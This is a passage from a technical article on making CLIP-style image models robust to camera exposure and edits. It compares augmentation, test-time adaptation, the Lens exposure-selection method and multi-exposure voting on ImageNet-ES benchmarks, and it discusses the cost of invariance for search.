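Wu and colleagues tested the module only on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels, not on CLIP-style models. It should be easiest to add to CLIP models with a ResNet encoder, which have similar blocks of layers. In a vision transformer, the module could rescale each dimension of the patch vectors across the whole picture. Training wouldn't need labels, because the module could be trained to make a filtered photograph's embedding match that of the original, which already works with the text encoder.

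### Augmentation and adaptation to each picture

Augmentation during training is an older way to make a network less sensitive. In Ramos and colleagues' experiment, it weakened the traces of image processing in CLIP's embeddings, but that result is weak evidence about accuracy.

Baek and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier rather than a CLIP-style model, trained with two kinds of augmentation. AugMix blends several edited copies of a picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through altered image-processing networks. With automatic exposure, the augmented model's accuracy was 53.2% on ImageNet-ES and 36.2% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, compared with 32.1% and 17.6% for a standard ResNet-50. Some of this gain may come from the larger pretraining set that the researchers list for the augmented model. Stronger distortions slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES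 in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, so augmentation doesn't reliably help with real camera settings.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to each new picture without using the correct label. One such method, TPT, makes many cropped and flipped versions of the picture, then changes the prompt's embedding so that the predictions for them become more certain and consistent. *Measurement Plasticity* tested seven test-time adaptation methods on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. All seven started from MaPLe prompts, which are learned from labelled pictures and raise accuracy on their own.

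| CLIP with automatic exposure | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Learned prompts | 52.6% | 39.5% |
| Learned prompts and the best adaptation method for each set | 58.2% | 41.7% |

The same CLIP model gets 87.6% of the original photographs right, so even the best method recovers only a small part of the loss. The researchers also added random changes of hue, saturation and brightness to the crops and flips, to imitate different exposures. This lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons, by up to 8 points. None of these changes can restore lost detail, so they probably only added more bad versions of the picture.

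### Letting the model choose the exposure

If the camera has lost the detail, a program can take the photograph again with other settings. Baek and colleagues' method, Lens, takes several pictures of a scene and keeps the one for which the model gives the highest probability to any class. If $P(c\mid x_p)$ is the probability of class $c$ for the picture taken with setting $p$, Lens chooses

$$
\hat p=\arg\max_p\,\max_c P(c\mid x_p)
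$$

For example, if the model labels an automatically exposed picture "bowl" with 45% confidence and a darker one "mug" with 80% confidence, Lens keeps the darker picture and the answer is "mug". The method doesn't require knowing the correct label or changing the model.

With all 27 settings, Lens raises the accuracy of the base-size OpenCLIP encoder from 66.1% with automatic exposure to 90.9% on ImageNet-ES, and from 38.8% to 67.6% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. (These may not be zero-shot results, as noted earlier.) On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, much of the gain comes from avoiding automatic exposure. One fixed setting, which Baek and colleagues picked because it worked best across all their models and both sets, gives 66.4%. The same setting gives 81.4% on ImageNet-ES, so choosing a setting for each picture helps more there.

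Some of the pictures that Lens chose on ImageNet-ES-Diverse were so dark or bright that people might struggle to make out the details, yet a ResNet-50 was more accurate on them than on pictures taken with automatic exposure. A camera that serves both people and a model might therefore have to save two versions of each picture.

Lens also takes time, which Baek and colleagues give as 2.41 seconds for all 27 pictures. That is exactly the sum of the shutter times, so it excludes any delay between shots. The 18 settings with the shortest shutter times take only 0.16 seconds. With EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier, these 18 settings work as well as all 27 on ImageNet-ES, but on ImageNet-ES-Diverse accuracy drops from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because that set consists of photographs of prints, which need more light than a glowing screen.

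Both sets contain only still scenes, whereas a car passing in a street would be in a different place in each shot.

### Voting over several exposures

Lens goes wrong when the model is very confident about a wrong answer, because one misleading picture is then enough to decide the label. *Measurement Plasticity* tries to avoid this by choosing pictures in a different way and letting several of them vote:

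1. The camera takes a picture with each of the 27 settings.
2. A program makes 63 cropped or flipped versions of each picture, which gives 64 with the original.
3. It compares CLIP's early features for each picture with those for ordinary ImageNet photographs and keeps the five pictures that match best.
4. Of the 320 versions of these five pictures, it keeps the 3% with the most certain predictions.
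5. Each remaining version votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

The score in step 3 is

$$
S_i=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_{i,l}^2-\sigma_{s,l}^2\rVert^2\Big)
$$

where $\mu_{i,l}$ and $\sigma_{i,l}^2$ are the mean and variance of the patch vectors in layer $l$ for picture $i$, and $\mu_{s,l}$ and $\sigma_{s,l}^2$ are the same quantities for ImageNet photographs. A score closer to zero means a better match. The method uses only the first three layers ($L=3$). With all 12 layers, accuracy on ImageNet-ES-Diverse falls from 67.3% to 18.2%, perhaps because later layers respond more to what a picture shows than to how bright it is.

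| CLIP with several exposures | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, one picture chosen by Lens | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| Learned prompts, one picture chosen by Lens | 84.4% | 64.7% |
| Learned prompts, vote over all 27 pictures | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| Learned prompts, vote over the five best matches | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Taking more than one exposure helps by far the most. Lens alone raises the accuracy of CLIP with plain prompts by 33 points on ImageNet-ES and 23 points on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, although a version of CLIP with learned prompts chose the pictures. Voting adds a few more points, and using only the five best matches instead of all 27 pictures adds less than one point.

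The full method isn't zero-shot, because it uses learned prompts. Without them, and with reference features from LAION instead of ImageNet, it scores 82.5% on ImageNet-ES, no better than Lens with plain prompts, and 63.9% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, about 3 points better than Lens.

With only six exposures per scene, the version with learned prompts still gets 86.7% and 63.8%. The researchers recommend it for still scenes where accuracy matters more than speed, such as automated inspection. Like Lens, it cannot help with pictures already taken, so for an existing album the only options are to change the model or the edited pictures.

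### The cost of invariance

A model that ignores an effect or a viewpoint can't be used to search for it. If a sepia photograph and its colour original had the same embedding, they would be equally similar to the prompt "a sepia photograph", and a search for sepia pictures couldn't tell them apart. Likewise, a model that ignored viewpoint couldn't pick out cars seen from above.

In practice, training brings embeddings closer together without making them identical. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine distance of $\epsilon$, their similarities to any prompt $t$ can differ by at most

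$$
|x\cdot t-x'\cdot t|\le\lVert x-x'\rVert=\sqrt{2\epsilon}
$$

If two versions of a photo have a cosine distance of 0.005, their similarity to a prompt can still differ by as much as 0.1, which is more than the margins in OpenAI's sample runs. A model could therefore tell them apart easily with the right prompt, but it could also give them different labels. At a distance of 0.00005, the similarities can differ by at most 0.01, and both outcomes become unlikely.

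Ruan and colleagues tested only how well their tuned models identify objects, so their results don't show how much information about viewpoint the models lose. CLIP is already poor at naming many edits, so making it less sensitive may not make text searches for those edits much worse. Searches by example and classifiers trained on the embeddings could suffer more, because they can use traces of an edit that a text prompt doesn't pick out. A robot may also need viewpoint information, for example to work out which way a mug's handle points before picking the mug up.

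A model that ignores a change can label photographs less accurately when the change carries information about the object. For example, a model that ignored colour completely would confuse lemons and limes as easily in colour photographs as in sepia ones.

One solution is to keep two embeddings for each picture, one from the original model for searching and one from the adjusted model for labelling. Omniview-Tuning makes this fairly easy, because its adapter and added module are small and leave the original weights intact. However, computing both embeddings doubles the work of processing each picture. Lens avoids the problem, since it changes only the photograph.

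A single embedding might also record the viewpoint without interfering with recognition. Wang et al. (2024), in *Pose-Aware Self-Supervised Learning with Viewpoint Trajectory Regularization*, trained a model on sets of three neighbouring views of an object, without labels for the object or its pose. They report that its features identify objects and are also organised by pose, with no loss of classification accuracy and better results on new objects. Their model learned without captions, so it is unclear whether a CLIP-style model could do the same and let users search by viewpoint with a text prompt.
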